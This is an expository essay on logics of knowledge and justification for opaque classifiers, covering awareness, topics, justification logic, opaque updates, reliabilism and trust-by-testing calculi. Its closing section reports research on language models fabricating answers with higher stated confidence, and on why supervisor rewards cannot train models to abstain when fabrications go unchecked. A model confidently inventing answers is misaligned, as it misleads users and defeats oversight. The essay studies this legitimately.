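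Halpern and Pucella also allow procedures that toss coins. The answer can then change from one run to the next, so they include the results of the tosses in the description of each world. *X*φ is therefore still either true or false at each world, and the language can also express the probability of a "yes".

Such a procedure might help an author whose rule has 300 features. To test whether a combination of feature values guarantees rejection, she generates 100 random papers that have it and answers "yes" if the rule rejects them all. Halpern and Pucella show that a "yes" from a reliable procedure is evidence for the statement but need not make it probable, because the probability also depends on how likely the statement was beforehand. Evidence in this sense comes in degrees, unlike the evidence in evidence models. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the combinations she tries guarantees rejection,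 and each of the others lets 5% of papers through. A wrong combination passes her test only about 0.6% of the time, but there are so many wrong combinations that about 98% of her "yes" answers are mistaken.

### Having the right things in mind

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Halpern proposed that an agent must be aware of something before she can explicitly know it. Being aware of a statement means having it in mind, not thinking it true. As Halpern and Pucella present the idea, each world comes with a set of statements that the agent is aware of, and the truth condition is:

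*X*φ is true if φ holds in every world the agent can't rule out and she is aware of φ.

If the set can contain any statements we choose, we can represent the author by leaving out *e*, but this only restates that she hasn't worked it out. A more informative version makes her aware of a statement exactly when she is aware of every basic feature it mentions. However, she is aware of originality, clarity, anonymity and the label, and *e* mentions nothing else, so this version implies that she explicitly knows *e* even though she hasn't worked it out.

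It works better for a user who has the dog classifier's code on her computer but has never thought about head shape. Her information implies that the program checks heads, but she doesn't explicitly know it. The model also doesn't have to represent her as wondering about it, because it contains no extra world where the program ignores heads. Representing Artemov's Ann, who had no idea that the stakes were too high, required a model like this.

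Kubono and Tojo (2025) argue in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic* that Fagin and Halpern's definition still credits people with too much explicit knowledge. Suppose two students have to say whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The proof needs the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. Both students have learned the theorem, but it doesn't occur to one of them. She is aware of the answer because the question mentions it, and the answer follows from what she implicitly knows. Fagin and Halpern's definition therefore implies that she explicitly knows the answer, although she can't work it out. Similarly, if we ask the user whether the dog classifier will label the cat "dog", the definition implies that she explicitly knows it will, even if she has never thought of heads.

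Kubono and Tojo solve this by letting worlds look the same to an agent if they differ only in things she is unaware of. She explicitly knows φ if she is aware of φ and it holds in every world she can reach by repeatedly moving to a world that looks the same and then to any world that her information there leaves open. Here is a small model for the user who has the code but has never thought of heads.

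| World | Does the program go by heads? | Label of the cat | Worlds her information leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (actual) | yes | dog | *w* |
| *v* | no | dog | *v*, *u* |
| *u* | no | not dog | *v*, *u* |

At *w*, her information leaves open only *w*, so she implicitly knows the label. But *v* looks the same to her as *w*, because the two worlds differ only over heads. At *v*, her information leaves open *u*, where the label is "not dog", so she doesn't explicitly know the label. If someone mentions heads, *w* and *v* stop looking the same to her, and she explicitly knows the label.

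In this logic, an agent cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of a particular thing. This seems right, because a user who can name head shape as a feature she is unaware of is already aware of it.

None of this helps with the author's case, because explicit and implicit knowledge still coincide when an agent is aware of every basic statement, as they did in Fagin and Halpern's work. Kubono and Tojo acknowledge this limit. They describe a chess player who knows all the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search, and they set such cases aside. The author who has the published rule is in the same position as the chess player.

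### Grasping what a statement is about

Kubyshkina and Petrolo have since written about limited agents in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026). The paper is about ignorance in general and does not apply its logic to algorithms, so the applications to classifiers below go beyond it.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, William III of England could consider whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war, and it either can or can't avoid nuclear war". He could know the first statement, but it would be odd to say he knew the second. In standard models the two are true in the same worlds, so he can't know one without knowing the other.

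To separate them, Kubyshkina and Petrolo give every statement a *topic*, which combines the topics of its basic parts, and specify which topics the agent grasps. They then define three kinds of ignorance:

| Kind of ignorance of φ | When the agent has it |
|---|---|
| ignorance whether | she doesn't grasp the topic, or φ is true in some worlds she considers possible and false in others |
| unknown truth | she doesn't grasp the topic, or φ is true but false in some world she considers possible |
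| disbelieving ignorance | she grasps the topic, φ is true, and φ is false in every *other* world she considers possible |

A woman who wrongly thinks her brother is in Rome has disbelieving ignorance of the fact that he isn't there. Failing to grasp the topic prevents this kind of ignorance rather than causing it, because nobody can disbelieve something she can't think about.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo restate logical omniscience in terms of ignorance and split it into three principles. Under the first, an agent who isn't ignorant of a statement isn't ignorant of what follows from it. Under the second, she is never ignorant of a logical truth. Under the third, if two statements are equivalent, she is ignorant of both or neither. Without topics, the principle about consequences fails for all three kinds of ignorance, the one about logical truths fails only for disbelieving ignorance, and the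 one about equivalent statements never fails. With topics, all three principles fail for every kind.

The principle about consequences would fail even for a perfect reasoner, so these failures don't all come from limited reasoning. Someone who knows that a contradiction is false isn't ignorant of whether it is true. Everything follows from a contradiction, yet she is still ignorant of many things.

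The axioms also bring back much of the omniscience. An agent who grasps the topic of a logical truth is not ignorant of whether it is true, however hard it is to prove. The author grasps every topic that *e* involves, and only one world is possible for her, so she isn't ignorant of whether *e*, and *e* isn't an unknown truth. Rossi similarly complains that topic-sensitive accounts in general make knowledge easier to get than it is.

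Disbelieving ignorance produces a stranger result, because its definition skips the actual world and the author considers no other world possible. Trivially, then, *e* is false in every other world she considers possible, so she counts as disbelieving *e* and every other truth about the program whose topic she grasps. Kubyshkina and Petrolo use a one-world model to show that an agent can have disbelieving ignorance of a logical truth, but this looks more like a fault in the definition. It would disappear if they required the agent to consider at least one world possible and φ to be false in every world she considers possible, including the actual one if it is among them.

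Topics help with a problem in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's own definition of opacity. A user who has never heard of convolutions gets evidence for the procedure just by reading "uses a convolutional network" on the box. In the new framework, she is ignorant of whether the program uses convolutions, because she doesn't grasp the topic. If the procedure condition also required her to grasp what α is about, the program would be opaque to her, as it should be. Her ignorance shouldn't be defined as an unknown truth, because she would be ignorant even if the box were wrong and the program used no convolutions. Kubyshkina and Petrolo acknowledge that their operator no longer applies only to truths and say that one could redefine it.

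### Naming the reason

Justification logic, which Artemov developed, replaces "she believes φ" with *t*:φ, "she believes φ for reason *t*". Simple reasons are constants, which justify accepted truths such as logical axioms, or variables, which stand for unspecified reasons. An operation called *application* combines them:

*s*:(φ → ψ) → (*t*:φ → (*s*·*t*):ψ)

If *s* is a reason to think that φ implies ψ and *t* is a reason for φ, then *s*·*t* is a reason for ψ. The combined reason includes the steps that led to it. The author's reason for thinking that the program rejects her paper combines the published rule with the description of the paper. Her reason for *e* would be longer, because it also has to cover other papers. With enough constants for the axioms, there is a reason for everything that follows from what she can justify, so she is still omniscient in a sense. But one could limit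 her to reasons up to a certain length.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* uses a well-known puzzle to show why naming reasons is useful. A driver in an area full of fake barns sees a real one, which is red. None of the fakes is red, so he knows that he sees a red barn. But if he believes it is a barn only because it looks like one, he doesn't know that it is a barn, although this follows from something he does know. With reasons in the language, we can say that he has two reasons for believing it is a barn, and that only the one that depends on its being red gives him knowledge. We can similarly distinguish a user who read the manual of her own program from one who read the manual of a different program that happens to work the same way.

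### Knowing that and knowing why

Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, use the machinery of justification logic for explanations. They stress that a justification need not explain anything. The length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the height of the pole, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that high. A rejection letter likewise justifies believing that the program rejected the paper without explaining why it did. Their truth condition for "she knows why φ" is:

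*Ky*φ is true if φ holds in every world the agent can't rule out and some single *t* explains φ in all of them.

An agent can know that a decision has an explanation without knowing any single explanation of it, just as a detective can know that someone murdered Mary without knowing who did. The author whose paper got full marks was in this position, because no single explanation worked for all 19 candidates. Liu and Lorini's definition of a subjective explanation likewise requires a single explanation that works for every candidate.

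Xu and colleagues' models specify what explains what in each world, without saying what an explanation is. Only a chosen set of "self-evident" logical truths must have explanations, so an agent can know that a logical truth holds without knowing why. But if she knows why φ implies ψ and knows why φ, she automatically knows why ψ.

We can represent the author who has the published rule by specifying that nothing explains the rejection in her one remaining world. *Ky* is then false of the rejection, although she knows that it happened. But in the model, what counts as an explanation is the same for every agent. The editor has the same single world, so the model implies that he doesn't know why the program rejected the paper either, even though he worked out the explanation long ago.

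The same problem affects one of Xu and colleagues' examples, someone who knows that Andrew Wiles knows why Fermat's Last Theorem is true but doesn't know why herself. In their models, she must consider several worlds possible, with no single explanation that works in all of them. This describes someone who can't tell which of several proposed proofs is right, but most people who know the theorem without knowing why it is true have never worked through a proof.

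### Explaining by conversation

In *Providing personalized Explanations*, Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) avoid this problem by giving each agent her own reasons. They also drop the application law, so an agent may have a reason for φ and a reason for "φ implies ψ" without having one for ψ. They say this is why people need explanations.

In this model, an explanation is a tree of statements that leads from hypotheses to a claim. The listener tries to build a reason for the claim by following the tree. Where she can't justify a hypothesis or a step, she puts in a variable to stand for an open question. She *understands* the explanation if her finished reason contains no variables, which happens exactly when she can justify every hypothesis and step.

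The editor could use this to explain the rejection. He wants the author to see that a paper that is neither original nor clear is certain to be rejected, though neither flaw alone would guarantee it.

1. He states the published rule and draws the conclusion in one step.
2. She replies that she can justify the rule but not the conclusion. He now knows that this step is too big for her.
3. He adds two intermediate statements: the program rejects every paper that is neither original nor clear, and it accepts some papers that lack only one of the two.
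4. She can derive both from the rule and the conclusion from both, so her reason no longer contains a variable.

If the listener had got stuck on an intermediate statement, the explainer could have broken that step down further or tried a different route to the conclusion. In Luo and colleagues' account, the explainer prefers explanations with the fewest parts that the listener might be unable to justify and, among those, the ones with the fewest steps. After each reply, he rules out the possibilities about her that don't fit it.

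They prove that if the explainer has an explanation the listener can understand, some conversation of this kind ends with her having justified the claim. The proof assumes that she replies truthfully and that there are only finitely many explanations to try.

Belief in this model is still closed under logical consequence. The author believed the rule, so she already believed the editor's conclusion, which follows from it. The conversation gives her a reason for a belief that, according to the model, she had all along. It would be more natural to ignore the belief operator and use only her reasons to represent what she has worked out.

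### Opacity in terms of reasons

In 2022, Kubyshkina and Petrolo suggested that justification logic could also represent their account of opacity, but left the details for future work. In 2023, Petrolo and colleagues still listed it among the formalisms they planned to compare with their own.

One way to do it would be to let *Inp* describe the instance, *Proc* state the program's rule and *Out* state the result. Suppose *d* is a reason to think that *Proc* and *Inp* together imply *Out*. The conditions could then be:

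| Component | Condition | The author's case |
|---|---|---|
| input | *s*:*Inp* | she has read her own paper |
| procedure | *u*:*Proc* | she has read the published rule |
| output | ((*d*·*u*)·*s*):*Out* | she has derived the result from the rule and the paper |

The output condition requires a reason that depends on both the input and the procedure. The rejection letter is a good reason to believe that the program rejected the paper, but it doesn't meet the condition because it doesn't depend on the rule.

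This would also make the three components independent again. In the repaired first-order version, the output condition was unnecessary for an ideal reasoner. If we drop the application law, as Luo and colleagues do, an agent can have *s* and *u* without having a reason for *Out*, so the output condition requires her to have done the reasoning. The author satisfies all three conditions if *Out* is the label. If *Out* is *e*, she fails the output condition, so the program is transparent to her with respect to its decision but not its explanation.

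In Luo and colleagues' models, an agent can have a complete reason (one without variables) only for something true, so the program is opaque to the user with the out-of-date manual. It is still transparent to the user with the manual of a different program that works the same way, because what her manual says is true. We can name her reason and call it bad, but nothing in the logic shows that it is bad.

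### Do these logics predict anything?

The table compares how the repairs treat the author with the published rule.

| Repair | Can it represent that she hasn't worked out *e*? | What it can block | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| a procedure | yes | any inference | the procedure |
| inference rules | only if she lacks a rule | inferences that need a missing rule | her rules and observations |
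| awareness of features | no | conclusions that mention a feature she hasn't thought of or, in Kubono and Tojo's version, depend on one | the features she has in mind |
| topics | no | conclusions on topics she doesn't grasp | the topics she grasps |
| knowing why | only if the editor doesn't know why either | the step from knowing that to knowing why | what explains what |
| reasons without the application law | yes | any step she can't justify | her reasons, including those for each step |

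Every model that represents the author correctly has to include, in some form, the fact that she can't or didn't work out *e*. Logicians have long worried that a logic weak enough to describe real people implies almost nothing about them. Halpern and Pucella make this precise by showing that, for any finite list of statements, there is an algorithmic model in which the agent explicitly knows exactly those statements. The same is true of awareness models if she can be aware of any set of statements and may consider no world possible. The only laws left are those of ordinary propositional logic, so an agent can explicitly know "φ and ψ" without explicitly knowing φ.

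If she has to consider at least one world possible, the awareness models regain a little structure, because she can no longer explicitly know two statements that contradict each other. This requirement makes no difference in the algorithmic models, since their truth condition for *X* doesn't involve worlds, but requiring the procedure to be sound as well would rule out such contradictions there. Halpern and Pucella's result also covers *impossible worlds*, where the program can have the published rule while *e* is false. Such worlds would represent the author's ignorance very directly, but logic doesn't determine what is true in them, so the modeller has to list that too.

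A logic that covers every agent has to cover the least capable one. Rossi thinks such a logic would contain almost nothing beyond the principle that someone in a position to know a conjunction is in a position to know each part of it, and he calls it "pretty uninteresting".

The objection is fair to the logics in general but less damaging to particular models. Pucella proves that once we fix an agent's inference rules, we can mechanically turn them into a complete set of axioms for what she explicitly knows. If the author can only apply the criteria to a described paper, it follows from these axioms that she can work out the label of any such paper but can't explain any of the labels. We could test this prediction by asking her, but it depends on the assumption that she can only apply the criteria, and someone has to find out whether that is true.

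Of the models described here, only Luo and colleagues' includes someone who tries to find out which steps the agent can follow. The editor doesn't know this about the author at first and learns it from her replies. He can still be wrong if she says she understands when she doesn't.

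## What can an agent learn from the output of an algorithm that stays opaque?

The editor could explain the rejection to the author step by step, but most people who use a classifier have no one to explain its output that way. The program returns "dog" or "high risk", and they have to decide what to conclude from that result without finding out how the program reached it.

When a user reads the label "dog" on photograph *a*, all she learns for certain is that the program returned it, written *C*(*a*) in the repaired first-order logic. To know that the photograph really shows a dog, *T*(*a*), she needs a reason to accept *C*(*a*) → *T*(*a*). She would have one if she knew that the program checks heads, noses and whiskers and that only dogs pass all three checks. She could also have one from seeing the program label hundreds of photographs correctly, even if she knew nothing about its procedure.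 So she can be justified in believing the output without having a justification for the procedure, which fits Kubyshkina and Petrolo's decision to make belief in the output a separate condition. It is less clear what she can learn from a program she knows nothing about.

### Opaque updates

So far, learning φ for certain has ruled out the same worlds whichever world was actual, so the agent could predict how it would change her knowledge. Cohen (2020), in *Opaque Updates*, calls such an update *transparent*. An update is *opaque* if its effect differs between worlds the agent can't tell apart.

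In Cohen's example, Ann sees that a clock tower in a foreign village shows 12:00. The clock works perfectly, but Ann doesn't know that. *Externalists* hold that knowledge can depend on facts the agent has no access to, such as whether her source is reliable. They say Ann now knows the time, but would have learned nothing if the clock had been broken.

A classifier can replace the clock in this example. Suppose a user submits a photograph she hasn't looked at, and the classifier returns "dog". Let *p* mean that the photograph shows a dog and *r* that the classifier is reliable, which in this simple model means that it never makes a mistake. At the start, she considers two worlds possible, and the classifier returns "dog" in both.

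| World | *p* | *r* | What she learns from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (actual) | true | true | *p*, so she discards *v* |
| *v* | false | false | nothing |

Cohen writes this event as

π = (?*r*; !*p*) ∪ (?¬*r*; !⊤)

where ?*r* tests whether *r* is true, !*p* is an ordinary update with *p*, and !⊤ is an update with a tautology, which changes nothing. In words: if the program is reliable, she learns *p*, and otherwise she learns nothing. If [π]φ means that φ is true after this event, Cohen's rules make [π]*K*p equivalent to *r* ∨ *K*p. Whether she ends up knowing *p* thus depends partly on *r*, a fact about the program and not about her state of mind.

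Standard logics of update accept two principles that opaque updates can violate. For events like π, which have exactly one result in every world, we can write them as converses:

- **No Miracles:** [π]*K*φ → *K*[π]φ. If she will know φ after the event, she knows beforehand that φ will be true after it.
- **Perfect Recall:** *K*[π]φ → [π]*K*φ. If she knows beforehand that φ will be true after the event, she will know φ after it.

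No Miracles fails at *w*. After reading the label she knows *p*, but beforehand she didn't know that *p* would be true after the event, since *p* is false at *v*. Anyone who insists on No Miracles must deny that she learned *p*, and so must say that nobody gets knowledge from a source without already knowing that it is reliable. Cohen suggests that the disagreement between externalists and their opponents is really about this principle.

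Neither side requires her to know how the program works. Suppose she had first tested it on photographs whose contents she knew and found it reliable. She could then predict what she would learn from a "dog" label, so the update would be transparent to her even though the algorithm stayed as opaque as before.

### Learning too much from one label

The two-world model has an absurd consequence. Once the user discards *v*, only *w* is left, and *r* is true there. By reading one label on a photograph she has never looked at, she has found out that the program is reliable. This is the *bootstrapping problem*, a well-known objection to externalism. Cohen reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

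1. [π]*K*p. The label gives her knowledge that the photograph shows a dog.
2. *K*[π](*K*p → *r*). She knows beforehand that she will know this after reading the label only if the program is reliable.
3. [π]*K*(*K*p → *r*). This follows from step 2 by Perfect Recall.
4. [π]*KK*p. This follows from step 1 by the *KK principle*, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it.
5. [π]*K*r. This follows from steps 3 and 4, because she knows whatever follows from what she knows.

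The model leaves out the possibility that the program is unreliable but happens to be right. If we add such a world, *u*, then at *w* she can use the label to rule out *v* but not *u*, so she knows the photograph shows a dog without knowing that the program is reliable. One of the steps must now fail, and which one depends on what she would know at *u*.

In Cohen's model she would know *p* there too. She couldn't have learned it from an unreliable program, so she must have learned it some other way. In Ann's case, Cohen imagines a benevolent God who puts the correct time into her mind. Ann can't rule this out, so she can't tell whether her knowledge came from looking at the clock, and she can't use what she knew beforehand about looking at it. Step 3 and Perfect Recall therefore both fail, although she has forgotten nothing.

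Cohen concedes that this example is outlandish, and it fits a classifier badly, because the user has just read the label and knows where her belief came from. It seems more natural to say that at *u* she would believe *p* without knowing it. At *w* she knows *p*, but she can't rule out a world where she doesn't know it, so she doesn't know that she knows it. This requires a different model from Cohen's, in which step 4 fails and Perfect Recall can stay. The model violates the KK principle, but most externalists reject that principle anyway.

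Neither repair deals with the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's original version, published in 2000, which adds induction. Suppose the user submits 100 photographs without looking at them. Each time, she accepts the label and notes that the program was right. At the end she concludes that it has a perfect record. Her reasoning requires her to know only what each label was and what each photograph shows, so it doesn't depend on the KK principle or Perfect Recall. But she would have recorded the same score if the program had labelled the photographs at random. The fault seems to lie in the test, which the program could not have failed.

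Cohen (2021), in *Dynamic Introspection*, mentions two better ways to check a source such as a weather app. One can investigate its mechanism, for instance by finding out whether anyone has updated its data, or compare it with independent sources. Someone who can't investigate the mechanism can still make the comparison.

### Justification from outside the algorithm

*Grounds for trust* builds a theory of justification, called *computational reliabilism*, on evidence of the second kind. Scientists can't establish that a large simulation is reliable by surveying its steps, so they need other evidence. Durán and Formanek name four sources: verification and validation, which check the program against its mathematics and against data; robustness analysis, which checks whether results survive changes in the assumptions; the record of earlier successes and failures; and expert knowledge.

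*Beyond transparency* extends it to machine learning. It defines an agent as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, where a reliable algorithm is one that tends to produce mostly true outputs. People must also have designed, coded and maintained the algorithm using "reliability indicators". Some are technical, such as error rates. Others concern how well the program fits established science, or whether it has survived testing and debate in the wider community.

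High accuracy alone is not enough to justify believing an algorithm's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It achieved an *AUC* of 0.954, which is the chance that it ranks a random photograph from one group above a random photograph from the other. *Beyond transparency* treats this score as being right about 95% of the time, which is not strictly the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the network had originally detected a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán argues that the outputs had no justification, because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions that played no part in the network's classifications.

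That verdict is surely right, but it fits the definition awkwardly. If the network did tend to sort new faces correctly, it would be reliable in the sense that most of its outputs would be true, and the only objection would be that the indicators were missing. The indicators could be part of what makes a belief justified, or just evidence that the outputs will continue to be true. The second reading explains the case better, because the network had no connection to what is known about crime, so there was little reason to expect it to succeed on photographs from another source.

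Either way, the definition depends on the algorithm's history, whether or not the user knows that history. Suppose one doctor has a carefully validated program and another has a worthless imitation in the same packaging. Neither has read a validation study. Only the first doctor's belief is justified, although both have the same evidence. This is another opaque update, with justification in place of knowledge. A hospital that wants its doctors to know which program they have must show them the validation studies.

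An algorithm can also be reliable in some places but not others. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs agreed with the local clinicians' best judgement. So *r* should specify for which patients the program is reliable, and a user needs evidence that her patients are among them.

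### Could the doctor easily have been wrong?

Real programs make mistakes even when they are reliable. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) describe a doctor who uses an accurate but opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will recur. They argue that even if the prediction is correct and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, she doesn't know the risk, because her belief is true partly by luck.

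Schmidt and colleagues base their argument on the *safety* condition, on which an agent knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Her belief has to be true in all the nearby possible worlds where she forms it in the same way. If only the system determined which worlds count as nearby, a doctor with a very reliable one would often meet the condition. But Schmidt and colleagues use a version they call Safety*, which depends on the doctor's perspective. Systems sometimes malfunction, she can't check the output, and the stakes are high, so from her perspective her belief could easily be false, however reliable the system generally is.

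Computational reliabilism doesn't contradict this, since it is a theory of justification and people can be justified in believing something they don't know. Externalists about knowledge would disagree and say that the doctor knows the risk if the system is working. Safety* resembles No Miracles in giving weight to possibilities that the agent can't exclude, even if they are remote. It may also rule out too much knowledge. A doctor can't check most blood tests herself either, and laboratories occasionally mix up samples, so by this standard she may not know her patient's potassium level. Defenders could answer that she can repeat a blood test or notice that its result doesn't fit the symptoms. She can't check a risk prediction even by waiting, because one patient's recurrence is very weak evidence about whether the risk was 10% or 30%.

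Some of the physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* judged systems by error rates, reproducibility and clinical validation, much as a reliabilist would recommend. But one radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." If a program declined to answer in difficult cases, the answers it did give would be safer, even though the program would still be just as opaque.

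### Opaque programs and opaque people

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their claims, and that nobody can take responsibility for what an opaque program does. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that human minds are opaque too, so if trust required full transparency, nobody could trust any scientist. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. But she can't fully explain how she reached the diagnosis, and an irrelevant feature of the scan may have influenced her without her noticing.

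She offers something else instead, which Peters says developers can also offer for an opaque program. Some tools highlight the features behind an output, and developers can test these tools by masking those features and checking whether the program performs worse. Peters doesn't think reliability is enough. He requires developers to ensure that their models are accurate, that experts have validated them, that scientists helped design them, that someone monitors and constrains them, and that the explanations are understandable and "sufficiently faithful" to what the model does.

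The comparison with people is a good argument against demanding *full* transparency, but a weaker one for thinking that current tools provide enough. We have long experience of how radiologists go wrong, and a colleague can ask one whether she would change her mind if the plaques were elsewhere. Peters admits that explanation tools still need improvement, and leaves scientists and developers to decide how faithful an explanation must be. His last condition also reintroduces a requirement for some knowledge of the procedure. This seems right for science, where researchers need to know what a classification is based on, but it means that he and the reliabilists agree less than it first appears.

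### Trust by testing

Logicians have also studied trust in opaque programs formally. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2025), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, give rules for proving that a program deserves trust. Their calculus compares the probability *a* that a program is supposed to have of producing a certain output with the frequency *f* of that output in *n* runs:

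- One may derive Trust if |*a* − *f*| ≤ ε(*n*).
- One may derive UTrust, the verdict that the program is untrustworthy, if |*a* − *f*| > ε(*n*).

The margin ε(*n*) depends on the number of runs and on how much precision the application needs. The intended probabilities must be explicit, but the program's actual probabilities may be completely unknown, so the rules apply however opaque the algorithm is.

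Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024), in *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations*, give models for the calculus and prove that it is sound and complete for them. A *theoretical model* of a fair die has six worlds, one for each face, and the probability of an output is the share of worlds where it occurs. An *empirical model* has one world for each throw, and the share of worlds where an output occurs is its frequency. A *joint model* combines the two so that the probability and the frequency can be compared. The worlds in these models represent outcomes or trials, rather than possibilities that an agent's knowledge leaves open.

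Suppose the makers of a diagnostic program claim that it succeeds with probability 0.9. A hospital tries it on 100 patients whose diagnoses are already certain, and it gets 82 right. If the claim is true, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

so 0.82 is 0.08 / 0.03, or about 2.7, standard deviations too low. D'Asaro and colleagues mention the 95% confidence interval as one possible margin. With the usual normal approximation, ε(100) is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.059. The difference of 0.08 is larger, so the hospital can derive UTrust. A program that really had a success rate of 0.9 would do this badly only about once in 100 such trials.

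With this margin, a program passes if it gets between 85 and 95 patients right. The chance of passing depends on its true success rate:

| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | about 68% |
| 0.90 | about 94% |
| 0.95 | about 56% |

A doctor would prefer the third program to the first, but the third is more likely to fail, because the rule penalises a program for doing better than claimed as well as for doing worse. Penalising both makes sense for a die, but for a success rate it would be better to count only shortfalls.

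A program can get Trust because it has been tested very little. D'Asaro and colleagues consider a program that shortlists job applicants, and compare the share of women on the shortlist with their share of the Italian population, about half. A shortlist with two women out of 10 gets Trust, but one with seven out of 30 gets UTrust, even though its share of women is higher. Trust here means only that the evidence so far doesn't count strongly against the claim being tested.

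A verdict can also change as the sample grows. In another of their examples, a die that shows a five in half of its first 10 throws is judged untrustworthy, but after 30 throws it is judged trustworthy. They say that longer samples make wrong verdicts as rare as one likes, but this holds only for programs that miss their target. A program that meets its target still has about a 5% chance of being judged untrustworthy at any given sample size, because a 95% margin shrinks at the same rate as the random variation.

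### What a passed test leaves open

If the diagnostic program had passed, the hospital would have learned nothing about its procedure, because a program that reads the scan can have the same success rate as one that reads the patient's age off the corner of the image. To find out which function the program computes, the hospital would have to choose its queries for that purpose, like the author with 19 candidates.

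A doctor also can't tell from an average accuracy rate how far to trust the program about a particular patient. If it is right about 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones, and one patient in 10 is a rare case, its overall rate is the claimed 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.9. Yet for a rare case, tossing a coin between two diagnoses would be more reliable. Kubyshkina and Primiero evaluate trust separately for each output, so that one can trust a die about threes but not about fives. This helps if the program's outputs distinguish the cases where it does badly, but here its accuracy varies with the kind of patient, not with the output.

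The test also needs someone who already knows the right answers. If the hospital had checked the program's diagnoses only against themselves, it would have counted 100 successes out of 100, like the user who never looked at her photographs.

Kubyshkina and Primiero add a knowledge operator, on which an agent *knows* that a program is trustworthy if it passes now and would still pass after any further trials. They imagine a die that shows each number once in its first six throws and then only sixes. After six throws it is trustworthy about ones, but the agent doesn't know this, because more throws would reverse the verdict. If the die instead repeats the first six throws forever, she does know, even though she has seen the same six throws in both cases. Her knowledge, like Ann's, depends on a fact she has no access to, which here is how the die will land in later throws.

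Kubyshkina and Primiero point out that no real die is so regular, and this matters more than they suggest. With a 95% margin and no limit on the number of throws, a fair die will, with probability 1, eventually stray outside the margin. Nobody could then know that it is trustworthy. The definition works better with a margin that shrinks more slowly as the trials go on.

### Observers who see only text

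Users of a language model often can't check its answers, and the model may sound equally sure of all of them. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider the question of what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model would report the conclusion in a world where the study exists and decline to answer in a world where it doesn't.

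Suppose the honest answer to a question differs between two possible worlds. If a model's answer depends only on the question, the model can't be honest with a probability above one half in both worlds, because it would have to give each of two different answers more than half of the time. Letting the model look things up removes this obstacle, but if a supervisor lacks the resources to check a plausible answer in either world, the answer earns the same reward in both. Training on those rewards then can't teach the model to give the answer in one world and withhold it in the other.

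Neither result rules out that a supervisor can sometimes detect a fabrication from the text. The second assumes that she sees the same thing in both worlds, but real answers often differ. In Mason and Anand's experiments, for example, models from four families stated *higher* confidence when they were making things up. As a guide to accuracy, stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, where guessing gives 0.5. A supervisor who trusted the less confident answers would therefore have an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72. That is not far below the 0.757 that Mason and Anand got from a measure of how uncertain the model was about each successive word, which the text doesn't show. But she would first have to find out that the signal is reversed, and she can only do that by checking some of the answers against another source.
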